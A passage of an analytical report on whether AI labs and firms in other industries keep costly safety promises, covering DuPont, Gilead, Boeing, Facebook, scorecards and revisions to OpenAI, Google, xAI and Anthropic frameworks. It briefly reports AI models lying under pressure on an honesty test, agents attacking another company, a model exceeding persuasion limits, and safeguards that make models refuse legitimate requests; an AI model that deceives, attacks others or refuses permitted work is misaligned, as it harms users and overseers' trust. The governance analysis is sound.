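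The company amended this commitment seven months before the release. Keeping it would mainly have taken researchers' time, although finishing the tests first might have delayed the model. So commitments can weaken even when billions of dollars aren't at stake. A lab can also revise a promise because the work turned out to be harder or less useful than it expected, which is sometimes a good reason. When a lab can change the text by itself, outsiders have trouble telling why it did so.

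### Does safety sell?

If customers would pay more for safer models, keeping a promise could raise a lab's revenue, and much of the conflict would disappear. There is some support for this idea in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and sales, NDTV Profit reports. But the company also says that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models, according to The Indian Express. The warning about its brand implies only that customers may leave after a visible failure, not that they would pay more or wait longer for a lab that takes unusual care.

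Businesses pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private and follows instructions, because the bank suffers if the model doesn't. It gains very little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and may find the safeguard a nuisance if it also makes the model refuse legitimate requests. The bank might still take a lab's care over weapons as a sign that the lab is careful in general, but the labs' most expensive promises concern catastrophic harm, which an individual customer has the least reason to pay to prevent.

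By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This fits the claim that its reputation for safety attracts business, but good coding tools would explain it just as well. OpenAI's third quarter is more informative, because its agents attacked another company in July and its revenue still rose by nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times. Businesses can take months to change suppliers, so some may yet leave, but there was no sign of a rush to safer competitors.

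Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, and it says stricter enforcement could affect its growth. Some of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety, but this is a rare published estimate of the sales a lab puts at risk by enforcing its own rules. It is larger than the cost of the four-week delay in the example where customers stay.

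A limit on use could also deter customers who don't want to break it. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Department of Defense might lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

A prospectus is not a neutral source on this. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that a company's disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud once regulators have approved them. Anthropic therefore has good reason to mention every way safety could cost it money, however unlikely. The founders' letter in the same document is more of a sales pitch, and describes the company as "deeply values-driven", KSAT reports. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic nonetheless played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to seem like a normal company. If he is right, its executives doubted that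 investors would see caution as a source of profit.

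## Do firms in other industries keep safety promises that cost them sales?

In the best-documented cases, firms gave up sales for safety mainly when they had another product to sell instead, or when a regulator was about to force them. The chemical company DuPont eventually kept a promise to stop selling a harmful product, but it took 13 years to agree to stop. Statistical studies cover far more firms, but they mostly measure pollution, accidents and injuries, and only one of the three main studies concerns a promise.

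### A promise without penalties

In 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But the companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

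King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 US chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

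The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their size and sector, and the data show fairly clearly that they improved no faster than non-members. After 1990, non-members sped up their annual emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about two. This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. And when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, members' slower progress relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left.

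Few of these companies could have broken their promise, because it was so vague. Responsible Care required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. The study is therefore good evidence that a loose promise without penalties achieves little, but much weaker evidence about a promise with a clear trigger, such as a launch condition.

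King and Lenox contrast the programme with one run by American nuclear power operators, which a separate study judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear operators' association twice gave its own critical assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But nuclear operators faced little competition, so a careful plant did not lose customers to a careless one. The comparison can't show whether the penalties or the lack of competition mattered more.

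King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. The chemical industry had moved some way in this direction by 2002, replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

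### Profits, targets and accidents

Commercial pressure seems to affect safety even where the law sets minimum standards. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the data, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

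This estimate is only just distinguishable from chance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own average, which counts against the idea that the link exists only because some managers are good at both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported hazardous incidents. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, and suggests that the regulator may have watched them more closely.

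Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that only just reached stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Companies that only just reach forecasts are more likely than others to have stretched to get there, for instance by postponing spending. Their injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in a sample of 868 firms and 35,350 annual workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints the researchers' own account. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the difference as one worker injured in 24 instead of one in 27, or about five more injuries per thousand workers.

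The higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes some safety spending. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, though the researchers could not randomly assign financial pressure to companies.

A later airline study complicates Rose's result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found accidents most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. For every 10% by which profits differed from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern because it assumed that higher profits always move accident rates in the same direction. If Madsen is right, firms are most tempted to cut corners when a small saving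 would let them reach their target, which is also what Caskey and Ozel found.

None of the companies in these studies had to choose between a sale and a public promise. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to hit a target, and the data cannot show what they were thinking. But the studies suggest a company can become less safe without anyone deciding to break a commitment.

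### Gilead's safer HIV drug

Gilead's handling of TAF, a safer HIV drug, shows how hard it is to establish afterwards why a company held a product back, though Gilead had never promised to launch it. US regulators approved Gilead's drug TDF in October 2001. A month later, Gilead applied to test TAF, a related compound, in people. It ran a two-week trial in which 20 patients took TAF and ten took TDF. In 2004 it announced that it had stopped developing TAF, saying the two drugs were not different enough. It resumed work in 2010 and won approval for TAF in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

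More than 24,000 people with HIV sought compensation from Gilead, according to *California Supreme Court Decision Leaves Thousands of People Living with HIV* (2026), a statement by the patient advocacy group PrEP4All. The plaintiffs say that TDF damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth, and that Gilead knew TAF was less toxic. They allege that Gilead shelved TAF to protect sales of TDF, and released it when cheap copies of TDF were about to take those sales anyway. The alleged delay is what the replacement effect would predict.

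Gilead denies that it knew TAF was safer than TDF. It says it would have gone "all-in on TAF" if the trial had shown a meaningful improvement, because it expected a superior drug to attract new patients and bring in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, even after lost TDF sales. Without such an improvement, Gilead argues, TAF would have replaced TDF's sales and helped nobody. Gilead says it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living long enough to develop the bone and kidney problems that come with age.

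The trial gives this defence some support, since two weeks with 30 people could hardly have proved that TAF was safer over many years. But it also could not have shown that TAF had no advantage, and Gilead decided whether to run a longer trial. Gilead's forecast also shows that the commercial incentive was weak, because an existing patient who switched to a safer drug at the same price would have added nothing to revenue.

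On 3 August 2026 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gilead, reversing a 2024 decision that had let the negligence claims go ahead. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, wrote for the majority that drug companies do not owe users of a non-defective drug a duty of care when deciding whether to develop an alternative that has not yet been through large trials or won approval. Early results are a poor guide to which drugs will succeed. The court cited official estimates that about 33% of drugs in mid-stage trials reach the final stage and 25% to 30% of those advance beyond it, so only 8% to 10% get through both.

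The court did not decide whether Gilead had delayed TAF to protect its sales. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026) reports that Justice Evans objected in dissent that the ruling gives drug companies "sweeping immunity" even when they delay a safer drug on purpose. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the court relied heavily on how little TAF had been tested. A company that held back a fully tested drug might therefore fare worse in court, which gives companies a reason not to finish the tests.

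### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont made a promise much like the ones AI labs have made about stopping. It was the world's largest producer of CFCs, chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. The company kept the right to judge that evidence.

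The company looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, then cut back this research around 1980. It had found some promising chemicals, but they would cost much more than CFCs, and few customers would pay the difference while CFCs remained legal. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but further limits looked unlikely under the incoming Reagan administration.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont publicly backed international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half over about a decade. Even then DuPont did not think its own condition had been met. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned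 over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

The science is the best explanation for the timing, because little else changed in those three weeks. But scientific evidence had been building for years, and substitutes and regulation made it much cheaper for DuPont to act on that evidence. The treaty had already limited CFC sales and created customers for the more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to make. It also covered DuPont's European competitors. If DuPont had stopped alone in 1980, those competitors could have taken its customers, and the ozone layer would have gained little.

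James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation because it stood to gain from the market for substitutes. That motive explains its support for a treaty better than it explains the sudden change in March 1988. The phase-out also went further than the treaty then required. DuPont kept its promise, but only when doing so had become fairly cheap. CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, around 2% of its revenue, and the company went on selling them into the 1990s.

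### Boeing's 737 MAX

Schedule and cost influenced Boeing's engineering decisions on the 737 MAX long before anyone had to choose openly between safety and sales. In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded in 2011 by fitting larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

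The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Staff noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and Boeing later got permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause problems. In October 2018 and March 2019 faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

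A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs on the 737 MAX, keep to its schedule and avoid anything that would require simulator training. But there is little evidence that Boeing's managers thought the aircraft was dangerous. They assumed that pilots would recognise a failure of MCAS, its flight-control software, and correct it within seconds. This assumption was badly wrong, but it was based on guidance that the whole industry used.

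Boeing's case does not fit the delay rule very well. The rule suggests that companies take too much risk because other people bear most of the loss, but the crashes cost Boeing itself about $20 billion. To avoid a loss that large, it was worth giving up the Southwest discount if training pilots on MCAS lowered the probability of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. The true threshold was higher, because training would also have made the aircraft harder to sell to other airlines. Fixing the software would have cost far less. A purely selfish company that judged the risk accurately would probably have done both. Boeing seems to have underestimated the risk, and the people estimating it knew which answer would suit the schedule.

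The choice became more explicit after the first crash. Boeing sent pilots instructions and began work on a software fix, but did not ask airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The US aviation regulator let flights continue, although it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and dozens of countries followed. The US regulator was among the last to act, and then kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months.

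### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook made a very broad promise in November 2017, after Russian operatives had used the site to try to influence American voters. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that protecting Facebook's community was more important than maximising profits, and warned that spending on security would make the company less profitable. Facebook's integrity teams, which worked on problems such as misinformation and hate speech, could propose changes to the system that chooses which posts people see, but senior executives decided whether to adopt them.

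Facebook accepted some loss of engagement, the time and activity on its site that it sells to advertisers. Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company's profit still rose by nearly 40% that year, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds.

Facebook often weakened or limited later proposals. One would have reduced the influence of extremely active users, who were more likely to spread misleading or divisive posts. Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2020 that Zuckerberg approved it only after staff cut its strength by 80%. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Horwitz reported in the same newspaper on a proposal to stop favouring posts that the system predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook adopted this for posts about politics and health, but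 according to an internal summary, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if that meant a material loss of interaction between users.

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook tested a system that demoted posts users were likely to consider "bad for the world". The strongest version reduced the amount of objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in The New York Times that the company chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits. In September 2020 Facebook also stopped giving extra weight to the "angry" reaction, which had once counted for five times as much as a like. According to The Washington Post, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. This suggests that the extra weight had done some harm for years without benefiting the company commercially.

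Facebook replied that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, and that the leaked documents gave a misleading picture. It also argued that advertisers don't want to appear next to hateful posts, so it has a commercial reason to remove them. Facebook had some reason to be cautious about changes that made people use the site less, because such changes may also hide posts people value. But in the reported decisions, it was much more willing to adopt changes that didn't reduce engagement than changes that did. Zuckerberg had promised something different, though too vaguely for anyone to prove that he broke the promise.

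### When do firms give up sales?

DuPont is the only one of the four that agreed to give up the harmful product altogether, and its circumstances were unusually favourable.

| Company | Already on sale? | Profitable substitute? | Who could see the harm? | Who could compel action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilead | The old drug was, the safer one was not | Yes, but it would mostly have replaced existing sales | Patients and doctors saw side effects, but only Gilead was placed to test whether TAF avoided them | Nobody, as the courts now see it |
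| DuPont | Yes | Yes, once the law restricted CFCs | Independent scientists | Governments, through a treaty |
| Boeing | Not during design, but yes after the first crash | No, though a software fix was possible | A few engineers at first, then everyone | Aviation regulators |
| Facebook | Yes | No | Mainly Facebook's own researchers | Hardly anyone, since US law protects platforms from most claims over users' posts |

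The power to compel a company is of little use without independent information. Boeing's regulator could have refused to approve the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS. In the CFC case, researchers outside DuPont could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites. King and Lenox, writing about the chemical industry, similarly suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

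The share of income a company stands to lose also appears to matter. In 2014 the US pharmacy chain CVS voluntarily stopped selling tobacco, which cost it about $2 billion a year, or under 2% of its revenue. CFCs made up about the same share of DuPont's revenue. By contrast, HIV drugs still made up 70% of Gilead's revenue in 2025, according to Stempel (2026). Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's revenue, and the 737 was Boeing's best-selling aircraft. A promise to withhold models puts most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income at risk, so the DuPont and CVS cases may make such promises look easier to keep than they are.

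We cannot estimate from these cases how often companies keep their promises, because failures are much better documented. Courts, crash investigators and whistleblowers have published thousands of pages about Gilead, Boeing and Facebook. A company that quietly delays a dangerous product has no victims to sue it, and may not want its customers to know about the problem. Suppose 100 companies must each decide whether to delay a dangerous product, and 80 delay while 20 go ahead. If the public learns about one in 40 of the companies that delay and half of those that go ahead, it will know of two companies that acted well and ten that acted badly.

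## What happens to a commitment when it would hold back a launch?

When keeping a safety commitment might have delayed a launch, AI labs have usually launched anyway, although OpenAI and Anthropic did withhold some models in 2026. The labs have rarely had to break a clear promise to do so, because their commitments were loosely worded or they rewrote them first. xAI committed the clearest breach. The most important rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

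### What the scorecards measure

Two large scorecards rate the labs on their promises, but neither provides much evidence about launches. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects ranging from testing to watermarks. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 52%, according to the published abstract.

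The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored nothing. But the researchers gave a company zero whenever they found no public evidence that it was keeping the promise, even if it was doing so in private. Companies have good reasons to hide their defences from thieves, so the true average is probably higher.

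Most of the items were also easy to satisfy. A company could earn points by reporting a model's limitations, researching privacy or supporting AI education, and no item covered whether it had ever delayed a model. OpenAI's 83% is therefore weak evidence of what it does when keeping a promise would delay a launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Meta got a D+ and xAI failed. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several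 of the reviewers share its concerns.

The index's most useful finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new documents. The grades hardly reflect it, since Anthropic had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition and kept it after dropping its pause commitment. A lab can apparently withdraw an expensive promise and keep its grade by publishing more about its models.

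### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would have people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave. That December, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

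Neither promise set a minimum time for testing, and OpenAI's report, published in August, rated GPT-4o medium. That rating permitted the launch, so the commitment never had to hold it back. But there is some doubt about the rating. Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If that analysis was right and the standard was the one in OpenAI's framework, the company broke its promise without knowing it. A week of testing was too short to rule this out, and OpenAI seems to have hurried mainly to pre-empt Google.

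Testing times appear to have stayed short after that. Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers just days with its newest models, whereas one tester had been given six months with GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This explanation is plausible for tests a computer can score, but less so for tests in which experts look for unforeseen dangers.

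### Late and missing reports in 2025

The companies that signed the White House commitments also agreed to publish a safety report on "all new significant model public releases within scope". Wang and colleagues explain that in the version Google and OpenAI signed, a model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than anything else in the industry.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But subscribers could use the model from the first day, and developers were paying for it by early April. Google published the report in mid-April, and critics complained that it contained little detail.

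Google's commitment fairly clearly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the model went straight to the top of a leading public ranking. But the commitment had no deadline, so Google could publish its report late and still keep to the wording. Google gave up nothing by doing so, which leaves the commitment untested. A reader who takes "reports for releases" to mean reports at the time of release would say Google broke it.

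OpenAI had a better excuse for GPT-4.1. It began selling the model to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI already had stronger models and released another, o3, two days later, so the promise probably didn't apply and this case too counts as untested. But OpenAI's argument overlooks some risks, because a model can bring new dangers without being the most powerful on the market, for instance by being cheap enough for many more people to use.

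Writing a safety report costs a lab very little compared with the revenue from a new model. Google's delay in publishing one suggests that a lab will put off even an inexpensive commitment when keeping it would hold up a launch.

### Two rewrites in the spring of 2025

The day after GPT-4.1 went on sale, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version tied a model's release to its level of risk and made no such allowance for rivals. The main conditions on an adjustment are that overall risk must not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival.

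This is an amended commitment. The clause makes some sense under the delay rule, since waiting achieves less once a rival has released a similar model. But it also lets the least careful lab loosen the rules for everyone. If a rival's safeguards stop 40% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still count as more protective. Only the requirement about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it meets that requirement. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute think that conditions like this encourage a race to the bottom.

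The new framework also removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had caused the most concern, from the list of dangers that could block a release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead.

A month later, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third level required the company to protect its model weights from most kinds of thief. Before the change, the only insiders this requirement explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's security no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released with third-level safeguards.

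Anthropic explained that the safeguards were meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unprotected model to make weapons. It argued that this was more likely to happen if somebody got around the model's refusals than if an employee stole the weights, which few employees could do anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable when Anthropic wrote the requirement. Anthropic amended the commitment. Whether it came close to breaking the commitment depends on whether its security met the old wording on the day of the launch, which its explanation does not address.

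Anthropic has said that in October 2024 it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. It may well have changed the policy's text then, but the October entry in the policy's change log doesn't mention this. Anthropic didn't record the decision there until 31 March 2025, seven weeks before Opus 4 came out, when it wrote that the promise would add "unnecessary complexity".

### A clear breach and two disputes

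xAI published a safety framework in August 2025 with an unusually precise launch condition. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

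By Gallagher's account, the limit had no exception for coding models, so xAI broke its commitment within days of making it. She also argues that honesty matters more in a coding agent, which can act on its own, than in a chatbot. xAI at first gave the model away through other companies' coding tools, so a delay would have lost it early users but little immediate revenue. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the test, just within the limit.

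Gallagher wrote her account of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks the labs' safety policies and brought the complaint. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. As the Midas Project reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that nobody gave it. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

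OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI more likely than not broke this commitment. The rule may have been unclear by honest mistake, but OpenAI interpreted it in its own favour when it had a model ready to sell. Its reading would also have made the safeguard nearly useless, since a condition that nobody can measure may never be met. The dispute has legal consequences too, because California now requires large labs to follow the frameworks they publish.

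The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk tests after "a material increase in performance", and this increase was clearly material. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose tests still applied, and later that Google had also run extra tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

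If Google ran the extra tests before launch, it gave up almost nothing to keep to its framework, so the commitment was untested. If it relied on the old tests, it broke the commitment. During the week when it mattered, nobody outside the company could tell which it had done.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Of the major labs, Anthropic made the most explicit promise to stop. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long criticism of what came after.

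Anthropic's promise always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are their own. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

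Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry and promises to delay its own models only in certain situations. The table shows what each version required if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards.

| Competitive position | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay a "highly capable" model, but only while the lead lasts |
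| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay a "highly capable" model until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most, because Anthropic says it is likely enough to end up in this position that it wants to prepare for it. Mowshowitz points out another change, not shown in the table, which is that Anthropic can now reach the dangerous level first. The 2024 exception applied only if a rival had already reached that level or was about to, and if the extra risk from Anthropic was small.

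The February policy also defined a "highly capable" model narrowly, as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. The promises to delay don't cover a weaker model, even one that could help a well-funded team make a new biological weapon. Anthropic promises to address that danger with safeguards at least as strong as those of its existing third level, whatever its rivals do. But Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not deliver them.

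Anthropic's old policy would eventually have required it to protect its model weights from foreign governments' hackers. Version 3.0 turns this requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. This is the clearest example of what Anthropic stood to avoid by changing the policy, since the security needed could have slowed the company severely. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it cannot prevent such theft.

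Anthropic amended its pause promise before any known launch depended on it. The change did not weaken the safeguards already in place. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a later model would have triggered the old pause, because Anthropic never clearly defined the safeguards for its higher safety levels.

### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The first revision, which Anthropic described as mostly clarifications, added that the company could still hold back models in situations its promises did not cover. The policy now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". This is welcome as a statement of intent, but a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

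At the end of April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy because the executives who decide on launches now need the trust's consent to choose reviewers.

In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new test is more specific and looks harder to meet. Although the change came shortly before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had little commercial reason to make it, because crossing the threshold would not have obliged the company to delay anything.

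The July revision matters more for launches because it changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines which models the promises to delay cover. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. For example, if the computing power used and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would raise it to about 81-fold.

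Suppose AI progress would have slowed to threefold growth without AI's help, but with that help it stayed at ninefold. Anthropic says such steady progress would not count as doubling, even if AI was making an enormous difference, because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration. But a lab could then come to depend heavily on AI to build its next models without triggering its promises to delay.

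The same revision lets Anthropic show its unredacted risk reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of nearly all staff. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of the material as reasons. Most employees will still see a version with minimal redactions, but fewer can check whether the public version leaves out something important.

### How Anthropic defends the change

Futurism reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also denied that the company was making a U-turn, and said that if its competitors were all openly doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. That is a fair description of the new policy, but the old policy did not depend on competitors behaving well.

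Holden Karnofsky has made the more detailed case. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies before he joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is well informed but not impartial. His best argument is that the promise to pause made it harder to judge risks honestly. He wrote that under the old policy there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes this, adds that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

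In the earlier example, a four-week delay with a rival in the market cost Anthropic $4.4 billion. Under the old policy, a single finding by its own staff could have caused such a delay, so the pressure is easy to understand. Karnofsky's admission also suggests that people inside the company took the promise seriously, because they would not have felt pressure from a rule they expected to ignore. The case for changing something is therefore strong, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it removed most of the consequences and left the measurement largely to its own staff.

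Karnofsky also argues that nobody knows enough to write good binding rules years ahead. A company that tries may have to choose between breaking its word and doing something burdensome that barely reduces risk. He says things might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power. Critics reply that Anthropic's leaders have done too little to create that support. One critic, I.M.J. McInnis, wrote that the company should be loudly telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

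### A mixed verdict from outside

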